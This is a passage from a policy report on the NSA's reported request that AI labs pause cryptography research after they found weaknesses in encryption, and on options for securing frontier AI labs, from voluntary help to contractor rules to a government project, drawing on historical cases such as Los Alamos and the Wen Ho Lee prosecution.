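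The process was designed for products that a manufacturer can fix. No single manufacturer can fix a mathematical weakness in a common encryption method, and fixing it means replacing the method in millions of systems. It is also unclear whether the rules cover a weakness that a company finds and reports to the government.

### The autumn of 2026

At first the labs published their cryptography research openly. On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and a new attack on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use. Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought the timing could hardly be better because the world was already moving to post-quantum cryptography, methods meant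 to withstand future quantum computers. AI could therefore test the replacements before everyone depended on them.

VandeHei reports that from the summer onwards Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The labs thought they could plausibly break it with enough computing power, but they hadn't done so.

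The administration then asked the companies to pause their cryptography research. According to anonymous sources cited by Reuters, all three did so at the NSA's request, Anthropic from October and Google in November (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, Geo News, 2026). VandeHei found it unclear whether all three had paused. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) describes a narrower request, to stop and then confine further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. The accounts could be consistent if the pause came first and the small team was meant to follow.

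On 30 November Anthropic published more results, this time on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. If the reported pause is real, it either didn't cover this work or didn't stop Anthropic from publishing what it had already finished.

On 2 December the NSA told everyone who runs or supplies classified and military systems to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies backed the call to upgrade.

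The officials didn't name the affected methods, so people guessed. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the warning to Anthropic's lattice papers, which would have meant the NSA was sending people towards the weakened methods. According to *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed, and he advised people to assume the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Bitcoin, which depends on elliptic curves, fell sharply.

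On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement to calm things down. They had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some encryption that protects the internet, and had promptly reported them to the government. The weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they had found the weaknesses. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the White House circulated the statement with one from Jay Clayton, who called cooperation between the companies and the government "essential".

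A day later, Reuters reported that the NSA was considering permanent rules. People in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive work on codes, the agency would see significant findings first, and commercial users would face limits on searching for weaknesses. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

*NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the NSA's denial of 8 December. *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that the denial did not settle whether the agency had asked for a pause. The denial is general enough that the NSA could still have asked for a pause in one field.

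| What happened | How well established it is |
|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses and told the government | Both companies confirm it |
| The weaknesses affect encryption in use | The companies and the US and British governments confirm it |
| Google reported similar progress | VandeHei reports it without naming sources |
| The NSA asked for a pause | Several outlets report it from unnamed sources, and the NSA hasn't confirmed or denied it |
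| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google paused | Unnamed sources say so, and no company has confirmed it |
| The NSA wants clearances and a first look | Two unnamed sources describe proposals |

### Whether a pause makes sense

Shafi Goldwasser, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for her work on the foundations of cryptography, argues against slowing the research in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). She argues that people can't prove a practical code is safe, so their confidence comes from years of failed attempts to break it, and research on attacks is therefore part of the defence. She accepts that researchers should sometimes delay publishing a dangerous result while others prepare, and she welcomes closer work with security agencies. But she thinks delaying discovery is very different from delaying publication, because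 foreign mathematicians can find the same results. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, though most cryptographers would probably agree with her about testing.

Intelligence officials fear theft more than rediscovery. According to VandeHei, they worry that China could steal the labs' work and use it to break codes. Goldwasser's point about foreign mathematicians doesn't fully answer this, because a thief gets the result at once and doesn't need to be good at mathematics. The labs' security probably can't yet stop a state's hackers, but holding back the research would prevent the theft of discoveries it might have produced.

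Another reason to protect these particular results is that spies already store encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. New encryption cannot secure messages they have already copied, but if an attack stays secret for ten years, many of those messages will have lost their value by the time anyone can read them.

This is a good argument for guarding the findings, but a weaker one for stopping the research. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and mentioned estimates that Chinese models were 90 days behind. If Chinese labs are working on the same problems, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the American lead. A theft would save those labs roughly 90 days on any one discovery, so a longer pause would give up more time than a theft would. The 90 days is a guess about AI in general, though, and nobody outside China knows how much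 effort its labs put into cryptography.

A small team working on isolated computers, like the one in Faisal's account, would reduce the risk of theft while continuing the search. It could start by attacking the post-quantum standards, because everyone will soon depend on them and a weakness found in 2027 would be much easier to fix than one found in 2035. Anthropic's lattice papers were work of this kind.

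The proposed first look is harder to defend. The NSA would learn of each weakness before the people exposed to it, and could use it for spying in the meantime. The agency's public push for stronger encryption in December is some evidence of good faith, because stronger encryption also makes foreign messages harder for it to read. VandeHei says the agency issued its warning sooner than the companies had expected. But he also says it had known about the labs' progress since the summer, and nobody outside the agency can say how it used those months. Soghoian argues that NIST should speak for the government on encryption. If NIST received each finding at the same time as the NSA, at least one body without a spying mission could press for disclosure.

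### What a request can achieve

How long a secret lasts seems to depend on how many capable people are looking for it. British codebreakers at GCHQ invented the method now called RSA in 1973 and told nobody outside government, but university researchers reinvented it four years later. Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for at least 16 years after IBM found it, because very few people outside governments were trying to break the kind of cipher it works against.

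In 2026 two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other. The weaknesses may not be the same, but the same kind of model found both, and any lab with a similar model can look for them. Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that foreign AI companies would do the research Americans couldn't.

But at home, the NSA has far more influence than it had in 1981. Inman had to persuade hundreds of academics who had no obligation to him and wanted to publish. Now most of the leading American work runs on the computers of three companies, all of which have business with the government, so the agency can stop it with a few phone calls. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the government is right to decide how such research proceeds and who sees the results. Reuters' sources, however, described frustration among the researchers,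 and said some foreign cryptographers feared that the government would classify their own work and forbid them to see it, much as it had tried to do with Shamir's.

The terms have also become harsher. Inman's 1981 scheme applied only to finished papers. It had published rules and a committee to hear disputes, and researchers kept the final right to publish. The reported request of 2026 stopped the research itself, and any rules, appeal process or end date it may have are secret. Inman's scheme probably lasted as long as it did because it was mild enough for most researchers to accept.

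Even if every American lab obeys a request to hold back, it can only give people more time to replace their encryption, which is slow work. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing it in their own systems in the first half of 2027. Federal agencies have until 2030, and many hospitals and local utilities will take longer. A 90-day lead is a very small part of the time needed.

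## Legal arrangements, from voluntary help to a government project

Section 4(c) of NSPM-11 offers AI labs voluntary help, and the reported pause in cryptography research is also voluntary, at least formally. The government could instead set security rules by law, attach them to contracts or take over the most advanced work itself. These arrangements can overlap. For example, a lab might follow a legal standard for most of its work and contractor rules for one classified project.

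| Arrangement | Who decides | Who pays | Who is bound | What happens after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary help | Each company | The company, with some free government services | Nobody, beyond what they agree to | Officials can advise the company or stop helping it |
| Inspected standard | A regulator, under a law | The company, while taxpayers fund the inspectors | Every developer above a threshold | Deadlines for repairs, then fines or a halt to work |
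| Contractor rules | The agency whose secrets the company holds | The company, which recovers some costs through its prices | Companies that want classified work | The company can lose its contracts, and staff can go to prison |
| Government project | The president and appointed officials | Taxpayers | Everyone on the project | The government investigates and punishes its own staff |

### Voluntary help

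Officials can start helping willing companies without waiting for Congress. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, suggests much the same kinds of help as section 4(c), along with security standards that officials and companies write together. But it rates this arrangement lowest for security. A company that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that don't, and a voluntary scheme allows it to do less.

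The electricity industry first tried to improve reliability through voluntary rules, which power companies set up after a 1965 blackout cut off more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States. Some companies never fully followed them. The industry body that ran the scheme asked for legal powers to make the rules binding, and Congress granted them in 2005, forty years after the first blackout and two years after an even larger one. The comparison with AI is somewhat unfair to voluntary schemes, because officials can talk to each of a handful of AI labs in a way they couldn't with hundreds of power companies.

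### Inspected standards

Mitch and colleagues compared security regimes in seven American industries, including nuclear power, chemicals, health care and payment cards. They found that a regime needs clear requirements, a way to check compliance, penalties, and a body with enough authority and staff. Where any of these was weak, fewer companies complied.

Their strongest evidence is about checking compliance. In the early years of the US medical privacy rules, the health department mostly let hospitals and insurers assess themselves. When officials began auditing a sample, they found that many lacked basic protections for electronic records. The number of investigators later fell to 60 at one point, or about one for every 17,000 of the more than one million organisations. With ten AI labs to inspect, 60 investigators would be enough to assign six to each.

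Outside checks can fail too. Researchers tested the scanning tools used to certify companies that handle payment cards and found that some missed known flaws. Government rules also go out of date. A 2020 audit found that officials hadn't updated their cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade. Congress let the law behind the plants' security program expire in 2023, so CISA can no longer enforce the program.

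In the RAND study, Mitch and colleagues could not say which regime works best, because there is little public data on how many thefts or break-ins these regimes prevented. They had better evidence on whether companies follow the rules than on whether the rules stop thieves. They also spoke to few current employees of AI labs.

They sketch three regimes for AI. In the strictest, Congress would turn the Center for AI Standards and Innovation into a regulator and sort models by the number of calculations used in training. Developers of models above 10^26 calculations would have to plan for attacks by foreign states and accept regular audits and break-in tests, which the NSA or CISA could run. Developers of models between 10^23 and 10^26 would face yearly audits, and developers of smaller models would certify themselves. Labs would report serious incidents within 72 hours.

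A lab that failed an inspection would get perhaps 30 days to fix a critical fault and 90 days to fix a moderate one. Fines would start at $100,000 for problems such as late reports. For the worst failures, they would start at $10 million and could grow by $5 million a day, up to a cap of perhaps 2% of yearly revenue. A lab with $20 billion in yearly revenue would reach its cap of $400 million after 78 days. The lab might be willing to pay that to stay ahead of a rival, so the regulator's power to halt training would matter more than the fines.

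A fixed threshold would also cover less over time. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, a model that takes 10^26 calculations today will take 10^25 in a little over two years. It would then fall under the lighter rules but be just as dangerous. The regulator would have to lower the threshold regularly or test what models can do.

The second regime would apply only to developers that sell to federal agencies, and the third would be a certificate from an industry group. Both would be easier to set up than the first. But a lab that fell out with the government, as Anthropic did, could escape the second by giving up federal sales, and an industry group would have to publicly shame its own members to enforce its rules. Mitch and colleagues don't choose among the options, because the choice depends on how much harm people expect from a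 stolen model. Their evidence supports relying on outside inspection rather than a company's own assurances, regardless of who sends the inspectors.

### Companies that hold government secrets

American companies that work with classified information already accept inspections under rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020). Each company needs a facility clearance, a decision that it may receive classified information up to a given level. A company can't apply for one itself. An agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor it, and the company has to need the information for actual work.

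The company must be organised under American law and located in the United States. The manager in overall charge, the security officer and the official who handles insider threats all need personal clearances. If the company loses a secret, it must investigate, then report the loss, the person responsible and any punishment. The government can suspend the company's own clearance, which stops the company from winning new classified contracts, or revoke it, which means the company must return all classified material.

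Foreign staff would be the hardest problem for an AI lab. The government can give a non-citizen limited access to classified information if they have rare skills urgently needed for a contract and no suitable American is readily available. Even then, they can't see top secret material or any intelligence information. So a lab's best security engineer, if foreign, couldn't read a classified NSA warning about an attack on the lab. Google DeepMind would have particular trouble because its headquarters are in London.

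Foreign investors are easier to deal with. The government looks at whether a foreign owner could influence the company in a way that exposes secrets or harms classified work, even if the owner has never tried. The usual remedy depends on how much power the owner has.

| Foreign owner's position | Possible remedy | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Too few votes to elect a director | Board resolution | The board certifies every year that the owner can't get at secrets |
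| A board seat, but no control | Security control agreement | At least one cleared American outsider joins the board |
| Control of the company | Special security agreement | The owner gets only a minority of board seats, and the most sensitive secrets usually need separate approval |
| Control of the company | Voting trust or proxy agreement | Cleared Americans vote the owner's shares, and the company can compete for any classified work |

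A state-backed fund from Abu Dhabi has invested in OpenAI, and one from Qatar has invested in Anthropic. A small stake without a board seat might need only a resolution. The government can also object to large foreign loans or heavy dependence on foreign income, which could matter to a lab that borrows abroad to build data centres or sells worldwide.

In May 2024 the Defense Department issued an instruction extending foreign-ownership checks to some unclassified contracts. According to *New DOD Rules on Contractor Reporting and Mitigating Foreign Ownership*, a newsletter from the law firm Wiley, officials could cancel a contract or make the company limit its foreign owner's influence. The law behind the instruction generally exempts commercial products, so the instruction may not affect a lab that sells the military its ordinary model.

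A more basic limitation of the contractor rules is that they protect the government's secrets, while a lab's weights and training methods belong to the lab. Under the presidential order on classification, officials can classify only information that the government owns, controls or has produced for it. A lab could do classified work for the NSA under strict rules in one building and keep its best model in another under no government rules.

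### The stolen fighter plans

Contractors' record with the F-35 fighter shows why that limitation matters. In 2009 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that hackers had copied several terabytes of data about the plane's design and electronics, partly by breaking into contractors' networks. Former officials told the newspaper that the most sensitive material, including data on flight controls and sensors, was on computers not connected to the internet. In 2016 a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, pleaded guilty to helping hackers in China steal American military data. Prosecutors said the hackers' targets included the F-35.

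The same year, hackers took about 30 gigabytes of data, some of it on the F-35, from an Australian engineering firm with around 50 employees. Parts of its network still had default passwords such as "admin" and "guest". The data were commercially sensitive and subject to export controls, but not classified.

In the public record, the contractors' isolated systems held up better than their ordinary ones. Nobody outside government knows whether hackers also reached classified systems undetected, but the known thefts are a reason to keep the most valuable files on separate, strictly controlled computers. They are also a reason to check suppliers, because a lab's cloud providers and equipment makers may be easier to steal from than the lab.

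The Defense Department had its own rules for sensitive but unclassified information, and at first it let contractors certify their own compliance. According to Mitch and colleagues, auditors who checked a sample of contractors in 2019 found that they did not follow the rules consistently. Some lacked multi-factor authentication, which RAND expects of labs even at its second-lowest security level. The department now requires many contractors to pass an independent assessment. Small firms complain about the cost, and some have given up defence work.

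### Arnold's middle course

In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, the political scientist Arnold (2025) proposes a way to close the gap in the contractor rules. He would leave low-risk models almost unregulated. The law would require developers of intermediate models to publish safety information but keep their weights and newest methods secret. For the most dangerous models, he wants government audits of data centres, security clearances for staff, and a new kind of classification that would make the models and the methods behind them state secrets.

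He would decide which models are dangerous by what they can do, such as plan strategically or act on their own. That avoids the problem with counting calculations, but testers would have to measure abilities, which are much harder to define. He sees the government's contribution as an investment in the labs and doubts that a full Manhattan Project is necessary.

Arnold has written extensively about the harm that excessive government secrecy does, so he is an unlikely supporter of more of it. He argues that publishing safety plans, which Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei had proposed making compulsory, can't keep out spies. That is plainly true, although Amodei's proposal was meant for other dangers as well. Much of Arnold's evidence about the labs' weaknesses comes from a report by Gladstone AI, a consultancy that has also studied a government project, so Arnold and Gladstone don't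 independently confirm each other. Arnold's plan would also put AI researchers under rules much like those for nuclear weapons scientists.

### The weapons laboratories

Thousands of scientists at Los Alamos and the other American nuclear weapons laboratories do original research under government secrecy. The Energy Department owns the laboratories, and contractors run them. In March 1999, after reports that China had obtained secrets about American warheads, President Bill Clinton asked an outside panel to review the laboratories' security.

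The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1999) concluded after a 90-day review that the Department of Energy had "the worst security record on secrecy" its members had ever encountered. The laboratories had mostly good guards and fences but were much worse at vetting people, protecting computer files and catching spies. Reports had raised such problems for more than 25 years, and GAO's *Department of Energy* (1999) reports that its auditors had repeatedly found weaknesses over the previous 20 years.

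The department had nine secretaries in 22 years, and managers had learned to wait for the reforming ones to leave, after which the old habits returned. In 1998 officials even resisted a presidential order on security. This is strong evidence that a government project would not be secure just because the government runs it. It also shows that inspections achieve little unless someone has the power to act on them and stays long enough to do so.

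The panel found no conclusive proof of how much other countries had gained, and it criticised politicians for exaggerating the damage. Its main recommendation, according to the Arms Control Association, was to put weapons work under a new, partly independent organisation. Congress soon created one, the National Nuclear Security Administration.

By then investigators looking for a spy had focused on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist whom Los Alamos had fired that March. In December 1999 prosecutors charged him with 59 crimes, 39 of which carried a possible life sentence. They persuaded Judge James Parker that Lee was too dangerous to release before trial. Lee spent nine months in jail, at first in solitary confinement except for one hour a week with his family.

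The case collapsed in the following months. An FBI agent admitted that he had testified incorrectly about Lee's behaviour, and Parker ordered the government to hand over a large amount of evidence. Shortly before it was due, prosecutors agreed to drop 58 charges. Lee pleaded guilty to one, keeping a tape of defence information that he had made on an insecure computer, and was released after 278 days in detention. Prosecutors had never charged him with espionage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lee’s Detention Ran Counter to U.S. Values, Clinton Says*.

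The U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2000) records Parker's apology to Lee for the way the government had held him. Parker said the government's leading officials had "embarrassed our entire nation", but he called the offence serious and thought a jury might have convicted Lee. Attorney General Janet Reno and FBI director Louis Freeh told the Senate that a trial would have convicted Lee on every count, according to The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer. The plea deal meant the government did not have to produce the evidence, including records that might have shown whether investigators picked Lee because of his ancestry.

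Lee had broken an important rule, and a lab would be right to investigate an engineer who copied weights onto a private drive. But the government was wrong to treat a security violation as proof of something far worse. Contractor rules already allow punishments of varying severity, which is fairer to staff and probably makes them more willing to report mistakes.

### What the crackdown did to the scientists

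In May 2000, while Lee was in jail, Los Alamos discovered that two hard drives with nuclear weapons secrets were missing. The drives turned up more than a month later in a secure area that investigators had already searched twice. Members of Congress were furious, and the Energy Department tightened security across all its laboratories, including those that did no secret work.

The department had already begun giving polygraph tests to scientists at Los Alamos, and Congress widened the programme. By 2003 it covered around 20,000 jobs. The department proposed that year to cut this to about 4,500, and in 2006 it ended routine testing.

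John Hamre, a former deputy secretary of defence, led a commission that studied the effects. He writes in *Science and Security at Risk* (Issues in Science and Technology) that many of the new measures were "misguided or misapplied" and lowered morale, especially at the weapons laboratories. Scientists came to believe that security staff cared more about following rules than protecting secrets, while security staff thought scientists didn't take spies seriously. This distrust was dangerous because each group needed the other to tell it what was worth protecting and from whom.

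There is less evidence on hiring. In July 2000 *The New York Times* reported that Asian and Asian American scientists were avoiding jobs at the weapons laboratories, and some academic groups called for a boycott. Hamre warned of losing talented people but gave no figures. The share of foreign students at the department's unclassified laboratories rose from 16% of staff in 1996 to 19% in 2000, though most of that period came before the crackdown. The measures probably put off some good people, but it's unclear how many.

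Hamre's commission recommended guarding a few "islands" of secret work well instead of thinly protecting an "ocean" of ordinary science. It also recommended making each laboratory's director responsible for both science and security. It found that Congress's creation of the new nuclear agency had left the department with two counterintelligence programmes under different chiefs, which made it harder to piece together clues about a spy. The laboratories' experience supports applying strict rules to a small number of people at an AI company rather than to the whole company, whether a regulator or an agency sets the rules.

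### The case for a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a government project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects AI to automate AI research and quickly produce superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than people. He thinks that whoever controlled such systems could gain an overwhelming military advantage, that no private company can protect them from China, and that no company's chief executive should command them.

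He therefore predicts that the government will take charge by 2027 or 2028. The labs might formally stay private and work under contract, much as aircraft makers do, while a few hundred leading researchers move to a secure site. He hopes a secure American lead would give the project time to make the systems safe, because it could slow down without losing the race.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examines how to set up a government project. Harris and Harris, who run Gladstone AI, spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including lab researchers, former intelligence officers and data centre builders. They believe China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. If so, the labs' apparent lead is worth little, since China may see their advances before the US government does.

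Their project would start with a new data centre designed for security from the start. They argue that a lab can't add that security later, because secure buildings and chips take years to produce. They also want the project to work closely with intelligence operations that would disrupt similar projects abroad.

Much of this rests on anonymous interviews, and nobody has published proof that China has penetrated every lab. But the claim about delay is hard to dispute, even for people who oppose a government takeover. The argument for government ownership also depends on superintelligence arriving soon and on officials running the project well, though several of the agencies' recent technical projects failed badly.

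### Objections to a government project

Keeping talent is the most immediate difficulty. Harris and Harris report that a large share of researchers at the leading American labs are Chinese nationals, which they consider a serious risk. A project that required clearances would lose nearly all of them, along with colleagues from Europe, India and elsewhere. Some would go to competitors. In 1950 American officials withdrew the clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist in California whom they suspected of being a communist. They let him leave for China in 1955, and he went on to lead its missile programme.

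A single project would also concentrate power, as Harris and Harris admit. They want safeguards like the nuclear chain of command, so that no person or group could use superintelligence unchecked. That is an odd model, because an American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent. Aschenbrenner answers that a company's chief executive would face even fewer checks, while a government has courts, elections and a constitution. This is a fair point against leaving everything to one company, but a weaker one against having several competing companies under a regulator, because each can expose or outdo the others. Secrecy would also weaken the government's checks, as it did when the NSA collected Americans' phone records.

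A government project might also provoke the race it was meant to win. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that China would not stand by while the United States built a decisive weapon, and might sabotage or attack the project. Harris and Harris reply that the race has already begun, pointing to Chinese plans to spend roughly $250 billion on infrastructure. Both could be right, but a project that openly set out to disrupt its Chinese counterpart would give Beijing a stronger reason to strike first than a commercial lab does.

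Finally, the project would be a more valuable target. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* examines the Trump administration's push for closer ties between AI companies and the weapons laboratories. Los Alamos already runs OpenAI models on one of its supercomputers. Sharing data with more partners gives hackers more ways in, and American officials might mistake the theft of a commercial model for spying on nuclear weapons and retaliate too strongly. But CSIS acknowledges that fear of that response could deter some attackers.

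Putting everything in one place could still make theft less likely. Suppose three labs each have a 30% chance of losing their best model in a given year, and the thefts are independent. The chance that at least one model gets out is

1 − (1 − 0.3)^3 = 0.657

or about 66%. A merged project would have to be more than twice as easy to rob as each lab before merging them made a theft more likely. But a thief who got into the merged project could take the best ideas of all three at once.
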